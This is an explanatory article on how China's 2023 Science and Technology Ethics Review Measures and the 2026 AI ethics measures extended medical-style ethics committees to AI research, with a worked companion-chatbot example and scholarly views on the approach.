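# China's 2023 Science and Technology Ethics Review Measures and their extension of medical ethics committees to AI

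## How ethics review spread from Chinese medicine to AI

An ethics committee is a panel, usually inside a hospital, university or company, that reviews research plans and decides whether the work may begin. Medical research has depended on such panels for decades. In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other Chinese bodies extended ethics review to other fields, including artificial intelligence, through the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (the 2023 Measures). Since 1 December 2023, organisations whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas have had to set up an ethics committee, and a few kinds of AI system also need a second review by outside experts. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments added trial measures for AI alone.

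Most of this ethics review system came from medicine, but principles for AI developers and rules for internet platforms also separately helped bring AI under it.

### What the committee does in medicine

When a hospital wants to test a new blood-pressure drug, the investigator writes a protocol, a full study plan that states whom the hospital will recruit, what it will do to them, what could go wrong and how it will respond. The hospital's ethics committee reads the protocol before anyone enrols. It checks that the consent form explains the risks in words patients can understand, and it weighs the likely harm to participants against the likely benefit to them or society. It can approve the study, ask for changes or refuse. After approval, it reviews periodic reports and can stop the study if the risks have grown. Americans call this committee an institutional review board (IRB), and Chinese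 researchers often use the same name when they write in English.

At a round table of Chinese scientists and ethicists recorded in *Research ethics* (Jia, 2020), the bioethicist Qiu Renzong traced ethics review to the Nuremberg Code, the set of principles drawn up in response to Nazi experiments on human beings. Qiu took two principles from the code. Research must be useful to society, with its risks kept as low and its benefits as high as possible, and participants must agree freely once they understand what the study involves. Institutional review boards (IRBs) developed to apply these principles by having other scientists, ethicists, lawyers and a layperson review the research plan.

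Much of the protection therefore depends on people who work for the same institution as the researcher. They need enough expertise to understand the protocol and enough independence to reject a colleague's proposal, and Chinese committees had trouble with both.

### Chinese medical review before 2018

China built its ethics review system piecemeal. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) begins its account in 2000, when the Ministry of Health set up a national expert committee on medical ethics. Rules from 2001 required institutions offering assisted reproduction to have an ethics committee and obtain informed consent, and guidelines from 2003 required committees wherever scientists worked on human embryonic stem cells. Provisional measures on biomedical research involving human subjects followed in 2007, and the ministry's successor,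 the National Health and Family Planning Commission, issued the final version in 2016. The final version required medical institutions and related research institutes to set up committees to examine informed consent, risk control and privacy.

The rules were detailed, but Qiu told the round table that the authorities had not enforced them effectively and that people with a conflict of interest had avoided them. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, classes the 2016 text as a ministerial rule, which ranks below statutes and State Council regulations. According to Zou and colleagues, breaking such a rule often led only to a notice of criticism or a warning. Zhang also describes how, in a related field, commercial pressure led hospitals to sell patients stem-cell therapies that were still at the research stage, until the government suspended all unapproved treatments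 in 2012.

### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered a gene called CCR5 in human embryos so that the children would resist HIV, which their father carried. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $412,000). Jiang (2023) reported in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* that the illegal practices included forging ethics approval documents and practising medicine without a licence.

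Accounts of the approval conflict. Jia told the round table that the IRB of the Shenzhen hospital where the babies were born had approved the work, and that its members apparently lacked the necessary knowledge of genome editing. The account that the approval was forged deserves more weight because a court case supports it. The Chinese debate that followed dealt with both the failure to verify the document, which the forgery account points to, and the lack of expertise that Jia described.

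The 2003 stem-cell guidelines already prohibited the experiment but set no criminal penalty for breaching them, so prosecutors had to rely on Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which covers unlicensed medical practice. Legislators responded in 2020 by adding an article on research with human genomes and embryos to the Civil Code and amending the Criminal Law to create an offence covering gene-edited and cloned embryos.

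The bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei, who later sat on the national ethics committee, gave the fullest account of official thinking on review. Zhai explained at the round table that until then only an institution's own committee could approve a protocol, and that these committees varied widely in competence. The government had now decided to govern by level of risk, so medium- and high-risk research would go to a provincial or municipal committee, or even a ministerial one. Zhai also blamed fragmentation, because MOST, the education ministry and the health ministry each had their own rules, with loopholes between them. Qiu and Zhai both wanted military hospitals and institutions supervised too. Chen Yongchuan of the Army Medical University, whom Zou and colleagues cite, added that the existing national and regional expert committees only gave policy advice. Members of institutional committees often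 held several other posts and served without training.

Both of Zhai's points reappear in the 2023 Measures. Listed activities must pass a second expert review outside the institution. Ten bodies issued the Measures, including the education ministry, the National Health Commission and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, so one text now covers the jurisdictions Zhai had described as disconnected.

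### A national system that names AI

China's leadership approved the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee in July 2019. Sources differ on when the committee started. Some date it to 2020, while Zou and colleagues give 22 October 2021. In the round table, which appeared in print in October 2020, the philosopher Duan Weiwen still called it "soon-to-be-launched" and said that its composition was nearly complete. Accounts that date the committee to 2019 are probably referring to the decision to create it. It has three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI, so AI had a place beside medicine in the national structure before China had any general rule on how to review it. Under the 2023 Measures, the committee advises MOST on important matters of review and supervision.

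The Science and Technology Progress Law, revised in December 2021, gave ethics review a statutory basis. Article 98 commits the state to improving its systems for the "governance of scientific ethics" (China Daily, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress*, 2021). Article 103 requires research institutes, universities and enterprises to establish ethics review mechanisms and review their scientific activities. Including enterprises matters a good deal for AI because companies do much of the work, and the older medical rules were written mainly for hospitals and research institutes. 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) note in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a briefing from the law firm Han Kun, that Article 112 allows the authorities to order an offender to correct a breach, and to stop and recover public research money. In serious cases, the authorities can also publicise the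 violation and bar the offender from state-funded projects for a period.

In March 2022, the General Office of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the General Office of the State Council then issued *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). An article on the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) website called the document the country's first comprehensive guideline on the subject and named life sciences, medicine and AI as the frontier fields it would affect. The Chinese text, published by 新华社 as *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), opens by listing the problems as unsound mechanisms, incomplete rules and uneven development between fields. The last problem applies well to AI, which had almost no ethics committees, while medicine had had them, however weak, for some twenty years.

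MOST also reused wording from the 2022 Opinions in the 2023 Measures. Article 4 repeats the instruction that organisations working in "life sciences, medicine, artificial intelligence" and similar fields set up an ethics committee if their research enters sensitive areas. Article 3 adopts the Opinions' five principles: human well-being, respect for the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risk, and openness and transparency. The Opinions also called for "ethics first" (伦理先行), which is close to the "ethical thinking ahead" that Qiu had urged at the round table, meaning that the rules for an emerging technology should be written before it spreads.

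### The second route, through AI policy

While health officials were fixing problems in medical ethics review, other parts of the state were writing ethics into AI policy. In June 2019 an expert committee under MOST released governance principles for "new-generation AI". Describing them at the round table, the AI scientist Zeng Yi said regulation had to cover AI products as well as the researchers who make them. The same committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. Its provisions are grouped by activity (management, research and development, supply, and use) and include self-review by developers. The norms are voluntary and do not require an ethics committee.

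The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its partner ministries imposed binding duties. Their provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks and selects what users see, took effect in March 2022. Article 7 requires providers to maintain several management systems, including those for science and technology ethics review, user registration, data security and fraud prevention. The provisions on deep synthesis, software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, took effect in January 2023 and contain a similar list.

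Both texts list ethics review without specifying who should sit on the reviewing body, what it should examine, or whether it may stop a project. A company could comply with almost any internal procedure. Some went further voluntarily. In an April 2023 commentary, *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023) observed that a good number of AI companies had already begun to build ethics committees. By early 2023, parts of the AI industry had a duty to conduct ethics review but no prescribed procedure for it, while medicine already had an established one.

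重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a review guide for the city of Chongqing, explicitly joins medical and AI ethics regulation by citing the medical rules, the 2021 AI norms and the 2023 Measures among its bases. Its list of activities that need review follows the AI norms in dividing AI activities into management, development, supply and use.

### Two rules in one year

Medicine got its new rules first, on 18 February 2023, when the National Health Commission and three other departments, including MOST, issued revised measures for life-science and medical research involving humans (the 2023 medical measures). The national ethics committee had already reviewed and passed the text. The measures (国家卫生健康委, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*, 2023) cover research on people, their biological samples and information about them, including health records and behaviour, and apply to universities and research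 institutes as well as medical institutions. 魏 and 许 (2024), in *解读《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》发展负责任研究与创新*, read the measures as extending both the institutions and the types of research covered. 张 and 张 (2025) explain in *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究的伦理审查批准标准及审查要点探讨* that committees also received new approval criteria, including the qualifications of the researchers and their institution and how the results will be published.

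This text could apply to an AI team that mines patient records to study a disease, but normally not to a team building a news recommender, because it still covers research that involves human participants and a medical or biological question.

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology dropped that starting point in its draft of the general rule, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)*, published for comment on 4 April 2023. The draft covered research on humans and laboratory animals, as well as work that directly involves neither but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the ecological environment, public order or sustainable development. A technology's possible consequences thus became a reason for review, even if nobody took part in an experiment. Most AI development that needs review would have to fall under this clause or qualify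 because it uses personal data. The final version kept the clause, and 顾 and colleagues found no substantive change to the scope.

The ten bodies signed that version on 7 September and MOST published it on 8 October. According to the covering notice in 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the Central Science and Technology Commission agreed to it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, identifies the commission in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* as a body directly under the Party's Central Committee, so the rule had backing well above ministry level.

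Officials gave mostly administrative reasons for issuing a general rule when medicine had just received its own. Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) listed the problems as "unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms", and Global Times' *China rolls out pilot ethical reviews measures on scientific and technological activities* (2023) mentioned the lack of universal review standards. A MOST official told Li (2023), in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*, that the measures were meant to be comprehensive and generic, with unified requirements for the basic procedures, standards and conditions of review in every sector. Zhai, by then a member of the national committee, expected a common benchmark to ease the coordination difficulties of earlier years. The lawyers 顾 and colleagues also saw a practical need, because the ethics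 documents issued since 2019 had been broad guidance that contained little an organisation could carry out.

These reasons support a single system of review, but they do not show that a committee designed for drug trials will be good at judging an algorithm. MOST seems to have largely assumed that it will. The system's medical origins clearly did change when review takes place. Concordia AI noted that requiring review during research and development is unusual among Chinese AI regulations.

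The general measures also allowed sectors to have their own review rules. Under the April draft, those rules could apply only if their standards were no lower than the general one. Article 54 of the final text requires only that they fit the "spirit" of the measures, which 顾 and colleagues interpreted as giving sector regulators more freedom to adjust how strict review should be. Medicine already had its own rules in the 2023 medical measures, but AI had none until MIIT and its partners issued them in April 2026.

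## How an AI project is reviewed

Under the 2023 Measures, the project leader assesses the ethical risks before work begins, using a method that the organisation's ethics committee has drawn up. If the project falls within Article 2, the leader then applies to the committee and waits for its approval before starting.

### Which projects and organisations the rule covers

Article 2 keeps the scope of the April 2023 draft. It covers research on people or laboratory animals, and work that involves neither but may create ethical risks, for instance to public order. Research on people includes any use of their biological samples or personal data. The article also covers any work that another law requires to be reviewed.

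An AI project can qualify for review in more than one way. Training a model on customers' messages qualifies because it uses personal data. A news-ranking program built from public articles may use no personal data and recruit no participants, but it may still need review because it could affect public order. The Measures set no threshold for computing power, user numbers or cost, so the project leader and the committee judge how serious the risk is.

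Under Article 4, an organisation working in AI or a similar field needs a standing committee only if its research enters "sensitive" areas, a term the Measures do not define. A small company may therefore have a project that needs review without having to set up a committee. Under Article 13, such a company commissions another organisation's committee in writing, as does a researcher with no employer.

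A committee has at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years. Article 7 calls for specialists in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, members of different genders and members from outside the organisation. It does not set a minimum number of outsiders, so a company could fill six of the seven seats with its own staff. It also does not reserve a seat for a layperson, although the IRBs that Qiu described at the round table had one.

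### What the committee examines

Under Article 15, every project must have scientific and social value, risks that are reasonable given its benefits, and a workable plan for emergencies. If people take part, the committee also checks recruitment, consent, privacy and compensation, much as it would in a drug trial.

Article 15(5) sets the test for data and algorithms. The team must collect, store and use data in line with national rules on data security and personal information. Its algorithms, models and systems must be fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable in their design, implementation and application. The committee also reviews the risk assessment, the emergency plan and the protection of users' rights.

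The April 2023 draft would have required a data-processing plan that complied with data security rules, and it applied the principles only to the "research and development" of algorithms and systems. The final text added personal information, the application of a system and the rights of its users. This is an improvement, because a recommender that harms no one during development can still harm people once they use it. Neither version specifies how a committee should measure fairness or how reliable a system has to be.

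### The seven activities that need a second review

For some projects the committee's approval is only preliminary. The organisation must then ask a provincial authority or a national ministry to convene a panel for expert re-review. The Chinese text of the 2023 Measures lists seven such activities in an annex, which MOST can change:

1. Synthesising new species that could greatly affect human life and health, values or the environment.
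2. Introducing human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into individuals in an animal's womb.
3. Basic research that alters the nuclear genetic material or inheritance of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or pre-implantation embryos.
4. Clinical research that uses invasive brain-computer interfaces to treat neurological or mental illness.
5. **AI:** developing human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
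6. **AI:** developing algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness.
7. **AI:** developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The April draft had called this a checklist of "high-risk" activities. The final title refers only to the procedure they need.

A committee can usually recognise the stem-cell or brain-implant work from the research plan, because the list describes what the scientists will do. The AI items depend on what a system can do or how strongly it affects people, which developers may not know until the public uses it. Under Article 5, the organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, so if it interprets an AI item narrowly, no outside panel reviews the project.

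In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) suggest that the AI items might apply to companion robots (the human-machine item), large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders (the public-opinion item), and industrial robots that make highly autonomous decisions (the last item).

### A companion chatbot, step by step

Suppose a private company wants to build a chatbot for lonely adults. The chatbot will remember conversations, infer the user's mood and adapt its replies. The company plans to train it on chat logs and test it on volunteers, so the project needs review.

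The company's committee has seven members: four engineers and a psychologist from its own staff, and an ethicist and a lawyer from a university. At least five must attend, including the different kinds of member listed in Article 7. The five employees cannot hold a valid meeting alone, because they would have no ethicist, lawyer or outsider.

Three engineers, the ethicist and the lawyer attend. Approval takes two-thirds of the members present, in this case four of the five, so the engineers need at least one outsider's vote. Full attendance can weaken the outsiders' position, because if all seven members had come, the threshold would have been five votes and the five employees could have approved the project over both outsiders' objections.

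The committee may approve the project, approve it with changes, require changes and another review, or refuse it. It normally has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, but can extend this in special circumstances. A company that disagrees can appeal only to the same committee. The April draft made the committee's second decision final, but the September text omits that wording.

The committee must also decide whether the chatbot belongs on the re-review list. A phone program is not obviously a "human-machine fusion" system, but 段 and colleagues think the list will very probably cover human-like AI. That is a law firm's interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. In this example, the committee takes the cautious view and sends the project for re-review.

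The province convenes five experts: three AI researchers, an ethicist and a lawyer. This is enough, because the minimum of five applies to the whole panel. In the Chinese sentence, the minimum (不少于5人) comes after both the peer experts and the experts in ethics and law. The English translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, could suggest that a larger panel is needed, because it has "no fewer than five peer experts" as well as experts in ethics and law.

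Members of the company's committee cannot join the panel. The April draft barred committee members only from re-reviewing their own organisation's projects, but the final text bars them from re-reviewing any project their committee has reviewed, including those it reviewed on commission for someone else.

Four of the five experts must agree, because Article 30 requires two-thirds of all the experts, whether or not they attend. They check the committee's opinion rather than repeat the whole review. Article 29 directs them to confirm that the opinion complies with the law and adequately assesses the risks and safeguards, taking into account the needs of technological development. They answer yes or no, normally within 30 days of receiving the request, and the committee then decides on that basis. The Measures provide no appeal against the panel.

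If the committee accepts the application on 1 September and uses its full 30 days, it finishes on 1 October. A request sent to the province that day should have an answer by 31 October. The two reviews together take up to 60 days, plus any extension and the time spent preparing papers.

After approval, the committee must normally check the chatbot again within six months, or within 12 months for a project not on the list. It can suspend or end the work. If the company later lets users give the chatbot the voice of a dead relative, the project leader must report any likely change in risk. If the change is major, the project would have to go through both reviews again.

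Two committee members can review some cases without a full meeting: projects with minimal risks, small amendments to approved plans, and follow-ups of projects that have not changed much. If either member objects or has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, including any expert re-review, and Article 39 forbids it to lower its standards.

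### Registration and sanctions

The organisation registers its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. It also reports on the committee's work and the listed projects by 31 March every year. It does not have to register other projects individually, so the government has no routine way to notice that a committee has kept a borderline AI project off the list.

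Article 47 prohibits obtaining approval by fraud, forging approval documents (as happened in the He Jiankui case), starting a project without approval, and going beyond what the committee approved. Article 48 covers committee members who help an applicant cheat, abuse their power or neglect their duties. Neither article sets a fine or a ban, so the authority with jurisdiction has to apply penalties from another law, such as the Science and Technology Progress Law.

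Under Article 49, the organisation is the first to investigate its own violations. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the body above it investigates instead. If there is no such body, as will often be true of a private company, the provincial science department investigates. Anyone may complain to the organisation or the authorities. For the chatbot company, the main check before release is review by the outside panel, though Article 34 can remove that requirement.

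### When another approval replaces the second review

Article 34 waives expert re-review for listed activities that the state already controls through administrative approval or a similar measure that includes ethical requirements. If a regulator had to approve an autonomous diagnostic system and examined its ethics as part of that approval, expert re-review would largely duplicate the work. The organisation's own committee must still review the project.

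In 2023 this exemption had a fairly narrow wording, with administrative approval as its only named example. The 2026 AI Measures widened it.

### What changed for AI in 2026

Accounts of the 2026 AI Measures give different dates because officials adopted them about two weeks before publishing them. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records their adoption on 20 March 2026, the date on the document. 段 and colleagues date publication to 2 April, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported MIIT's announcement the next day. The Measures' last article makes them effective on issue, which points to 20 March, although Han Kun's lawyers say they took effect on 2 April.

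The Cyberspace Administration of China, which had not signed the 2023 Measures, was among the ten departments that issued the new text. MIIT's explanation describes the 2023 Measures as the general foundation and the new text as an adaptation of their scope, application papers, review criteria and simplified procedure. Under Article 35, the 2023 Measures govern anything the new text omits, so the seven-member minimum and the two-thirds votes still apply. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European readers, gives five as the usual minimum size of a committee, but five is the number of members who must attend a meeting.

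The move away from medicine is clearest in what applicants must submit. The 2023 Measures required consent forms and documents on the origin of biological samples, data and laboratory animals. Article 12 of the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures instead requires applicants to explain how the algorithm works, where the data come from and how the team obtained them, how the team will test the system, what product it expects to build and who will use it. The chatbot company would have to explain how its program infers mood and how it plans to test the replies. Its volunteers would presumably still have to consent under the 2023 Measures.

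The August 2025 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final text mentions only the expected application. A committee can still ask whether fraudsters could use a chatbot to win a victim's trust, but the applicant has no explicit duty to consider this.

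Article 15 replaces the single paragraph on data and algorithms with six criteria:

- **Human well-being:** the project has scientific and social value, and its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** the team selects training data reasonably and takes steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, users can intervene, and the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
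- **Transparency and explainability:** the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses technical means to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability:** logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** the team protects private data throughout.

The draft had no privacy criterion and covered well-being only in a general paragraph at the end. For a companion chatbot, 段 and colleagues consider well-being and controllability the most important criteria, because the main dangers are damage to users' mental health and emotional manipulation. The criteria give a committee much better questions to ask than the 2023 text did. But they still rely on words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" and provide no test that would let two committees reach the same answer.

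The definition of minimal risk, which qualifies a project for the simplified procedure, also changed. In 2023 it meant the ordinary risks of daily life or of a health check-up. The new text keeps only the risks of daily life. A check-up was an odd standard for software, but it was concrete. Many people now use recommendation feeds and chatbots every day, so a lenient committee could treat much AI work as minimal risk.

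Organisations without a capable committee can now ask a service centre to review their projects. Article 11 lets provinces and ministries establish these centres, which can also train staff and give advice. The 2023 Measures had only encouraged the authorities to explore such centres. MIIT began a pilot programme in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The authorities may also entrust a centre with expert re-review, but the final text forbids one centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project. The August draft lacked this safeguard.

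That draft required a committee only of organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", so an unprepared company could have exempted itself. The final Article 9 restores the 2023 rule, including its condition about sensitive research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* therefore overstates the requirement by saying that every company developing AI must have a committee.

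The three AI items on the re-review list stayed the same. Several smaller rules changed:

| Matter | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions named | Approve; approve with changes; review again after changes; refuse | Approve; review again after changes; refuse |
| Appeal to the committee | No deadlines | Three working days to appeal; seven for a new decision if the appeal is well founded |
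| Where to request expert re-review | Provincial authority or national ministry | Ministry for centrally owned enterprises and institutions; province for others |
| Emergency review | 72 hours, including expert re-review | 72 hours; 36 for the stage before expert re-review |
| Control of the re-review list | MOST | MIIT and MOST, with other departments |
| Source of penalties | Laws and regulations in general | Named laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

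The list of decisions in the Chinese text ends with "etc." (等), so a committee can probably still approve a project with changes. Geopolitechs' translation has "approval after modification" where the Chinese text requires another review. The August draft named only the Science and Technology Progress Law as a basis for penalties. The Measures name more laws, which gives regulators more legal grounds for penalties, but SESEC notes that the Measures still set no penalties of their own.

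### Does filing require proof of ethics review?

Filing means registering algorithms and generative AI services with the internet regulator. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that providers of recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis services must file if their services have "public opinion attributes" or can mobilise society.

None of the 37 articles requires companies to "submit proof of ethical review during algorithm filing", although Geopolitechs writes that the new system does. The papers listed in Article 12 go to the committee or service centre, and registrations under Article 30 go to the science ethics platform. Only Article 26 mentions filing, which can exempt a company from the second review. The internet regulator could still ask for evidence of ethics review under its own rules, which already require some providers to maintain an ethics review system.

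Article 26 extends the old exemption to AI activities subject to registration, filing or approval, in areas such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. It also requires that compliance with ethical standards be 审批条件、监管内容, literally "approval condition, regulatory content". The Chinese comma between the two terms can mean "and" or "or". CSET translated it as "and" in both Article 34 of the 2023 Measures and the August draft of Article 26, while Geopolitechs translated it as "or".

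The choice affects how many systems an outside panel will review. With "and", a filing would rarely qualify, because it is a registration and not strictly an approval. With "or", ethics supervision by the regulator within the filing regime could be enough. The second reading seems better, because under the first the word "filing" in Article 26 would have little effect, and because MIIT presents the exemption in its explanation as relief for companies. The second reading would also exempt many of the systems in the public-opinion item from expert re-review, since these are largely the systems whose providers must file. They would still need approval from a committee or service centre.

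Separate rules on human-like companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, require a safety assessment when a provider launches such a service and again when the service reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the draft of those rules also required providers to have an ethics review system. 段 and colleagues say the chatbot company may skip expert re-review if it has completed the assessment and the filing, and if the filing process makes ethics a condition of approval. The 2026 AI Measures do not name any filing that meets this condition, so a company that skips re-review is relying on its own reading of Article 26.

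## Three views on whether a medical model suits AI

Writers on research ethics disagree about whether a committee designed for drug trials can judge an AI system. Some would adapt the medical model, some would apply it to fewer projects, and others think a committee is the wrong tool. These views overlap, because some of the sharpest critics of committees want to keep them.

### Keep the medical model and adapt it

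Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) defend extending medical review to AI in *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review*, an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal. They argue that medicine already had detailed rules and fairly mature committees, while AI had scandals and few ethical rules. Their examples are AI-assisted fraud, face-swapping and the use of customers' data to charge loyal ones more. Reviewing a plan in advance lets a committee ask about such abuses while the design is still easy to change, instead of leaving a regulator to limit the damage after complaints arrive.

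Zhou and colleagues also approve of how the 2023 Measures changed the medical voting rule. Under the 2023 medical measures, a decision needs votes from more than half of all committee members, while the 2023 Measures require two-thirds of those who attend. If five members of an 11-person committee attend, they cannot reach the six votes needed under the medical rule, but four votes are enough under the 2023 Measures. The three authors think this suits small or newly formed committees outside medicine. It makes meetings easier to hold, but it also lets a minority of the committee make decisions.

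Their main hope is expert re-review, which they call the soul of the system. They describe it as a move from organisations judging themselves to judgement by experts and the public, but the panel has only experts and no seat for the public. They also compare re-review with bodies in the European Union, Britain and the United States that examine high-risk research and help decide whether to fund it. That comparison suits universities better than AI companies, many of which pay for their own research.

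The obvious objection is that Chinese committees often fail to review anything, and much of the evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues. They write that grant deadlines are so tight that many committees approve applications without reviewing them. Most AI research institutes and companies had no committee, and some that knew they needed one deliberately avoided setting one up. They also say it is unrealistic to rely on researchers and their employers to report the projects that need expert re-review.

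Zhou and colleagues reply that the system should be strengthened with regional committees for small institutes, certification of committees, more detailed guidance for expert panels and tougher penalties. Sichuan province has already asked institutions to nominate experts with a senior title or a doctorate for its pool of reviewers. These remedies would help an organisation that wants to review its work properly but lacks the skill. They would do much less about a company that hides a project, since even a very good panel can review only the projects submitted to it.

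The adapted model looks strongest in medical imaging. In August 2026 the medical subcommittee of the national ethics committee issued guidelines for research on AI that reads CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), researchers must obtain informed consent, participants may withdraw their authorisation at any time, and doctors make the final diagnosis. The guidelines also forbid researchers to exaggerate a model's performance and stress fairness, because unbalanced training samples can bias diagnoses.

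Most of this is ordinary medical ethics with a few additions for software. *Exploration of Implementation Paths of Ethical Review in Medical Artificial Intelligence Research*, a Chinese study of how committees should handle such projects, similarly recommends that they keep their focus on consent and the balance of risk and benefit, and bring in software engineers and computer scientists. Even here the medical model fits imperfectly, because withdrawal can be harder than in a drug trial, where a patient who leaves stops taking the drug. By the time a patient withdraws a scan, it may already have helped to train the model, and removing its influence can mean training the model again.

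Imaging also has advantages that most AI, such as a news recommender, lacks. The researchers can identify the patients, the committee understands the disease, and a doctor can catch the program's mistakes before they harm a patient.

Some Western researchers also favour adaptation. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethics Review of AI research* on a half-day workshop that Oxford University held in March 2024 for AI researchers, ethicists and members of its ethics committees. Participants generally agreed that existing review was a good basis for AI research, but they wanted faster decisions, periodic reviews and a list of specialists for committees to consult. Some worried that committees would be too strict with projects merely because they used AI. The participants' views are useful because they know the system, but they were judging university research and many worked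 in health, so their views give little reason to expect that existing review would be a good basis inside a technology company.

### Keep review for fewer projects

Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, agrees in *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System* (2025) that review in China is often an empty formality. Zhou and colleagues mostly blame weak institutions, but Zhao blames confusion about what ethics review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague.

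Zhao argues that ethics review is a judgement of reasonableness. It rests on social norms that the law does not enforce, so it produces a moral opinion about whether a use of technology is acceptable. For example, a safety assessment can measure how often a companion chatbot that speaks in a dead relative's voice gives dangerous advice, but deciding whether a company should offer that voice to a grieving person at all requires a judgement of reasonableness. The criteria in the 2026 AI Measures, published after Zhao's article, fit this description quite well. Three of the six use the word "reasonable" (合理), applying it to the balance of risk and benefit, the choice of data and design, and the disclosure of information.

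If review is a judgement of this kind, it makes little sense to require it everywhere. Zhao would require only organisations working in sensitive fields to form a review committee. Review would cover new uses of AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of gatekeeper technology companies. The authorities would consider the committee's findings alongside the safety assessment when deciding what measures to take.

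Part of this is already law, since Article 4 of the 2023 Measures requires a committee only where research enters sensitive areas. Zhao's proposal goes further by separating an ethics committee from an ethics review committee. The Chinese text of the Measures combines the two as a "science and technology ethics (review) committee", so the same people may train the engineers, advise them and then approve their work. Engineers might speak more freely to advisers who cannot stop their project.

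The review procedure is binding, however soft the standards, because a project that needs approval may not start without it. Reviews therefore have some force, though a critic could object that holding fewer of them will not make them better if the norms behind them are still not binding. Joining the findings to a safety assessment would also give the authorities a reason to read them. The 2026 AI Measures took a different approach. The exemption in Article 26 can let filing replace expert re-review, but it gives the ethics committee's findings no extra weight.

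Narrowing is also difficult because someone must decide which projects are sensitive before anyone has reviewed them. At present, the organisation itself decides. Zhao's gatekeeper category partly avoids this problem, because a regulator can tell from outside whether a company is large and powerful. The other two categories still depend on what the company reports.

*人工智能伦理的法律性质* (The Legal Nature of AI Ethics), another Chinese law article, gives another reason to treat AI differently. It compares AI ethics with biomedical ethics and finds that in AI, developers can build some moral rules into the technology, the rules depend more on the setting, and procedure has to follow the technical process. A team can test whether a lending model rejects one group more often than another and repeat the test after each change. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to American healthcare,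 matching the review to a project's maturity and potential effect on people. An early prototype would then get less scrutiny than a system about to be used with patients.

### The committee is the wrong instrument

The third view concerns the people committees were created to protect. In a drug trial, the committee can see who will take the drug, at what dose, and when the trial ends. But an AI system may harm people who never took part in any research, and its developers may change it many times after approval.

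Friesen, Douglas-Jones, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI-driven health research*, examined where the IRB came from and how it handles AI in universities and companies. They had noticed that Facebook and Google's DeepMind were building their own boards, borrowing some features of the IRB and leaving out others. Friesen describes many such boards as "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view" in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*.

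One weakness is that an IRB reviews only what counts as research. A program that American hospitals used to find patients with complex health needs underestimated the needs of Black patients. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that no IRB had oversight because the hospitals had adopted the program for case management. Friesen and colleagues recommended that risk and uncertainty, rather than the label "research", determine what gets reviewed. They wanted to fix the IRB, so their work supports the third view's account of the problem more than its conclusion.

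American law also limits what IRBs review. The federal rule on human research, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, excludes the "possible long-range effects" of using a study's findings, such as a change in public policy. Margaret Levi of Stanford University, who helped design a separate review of research's effects on society, told Relias Media that the law prohibits IRBs from considering downstream consequences.

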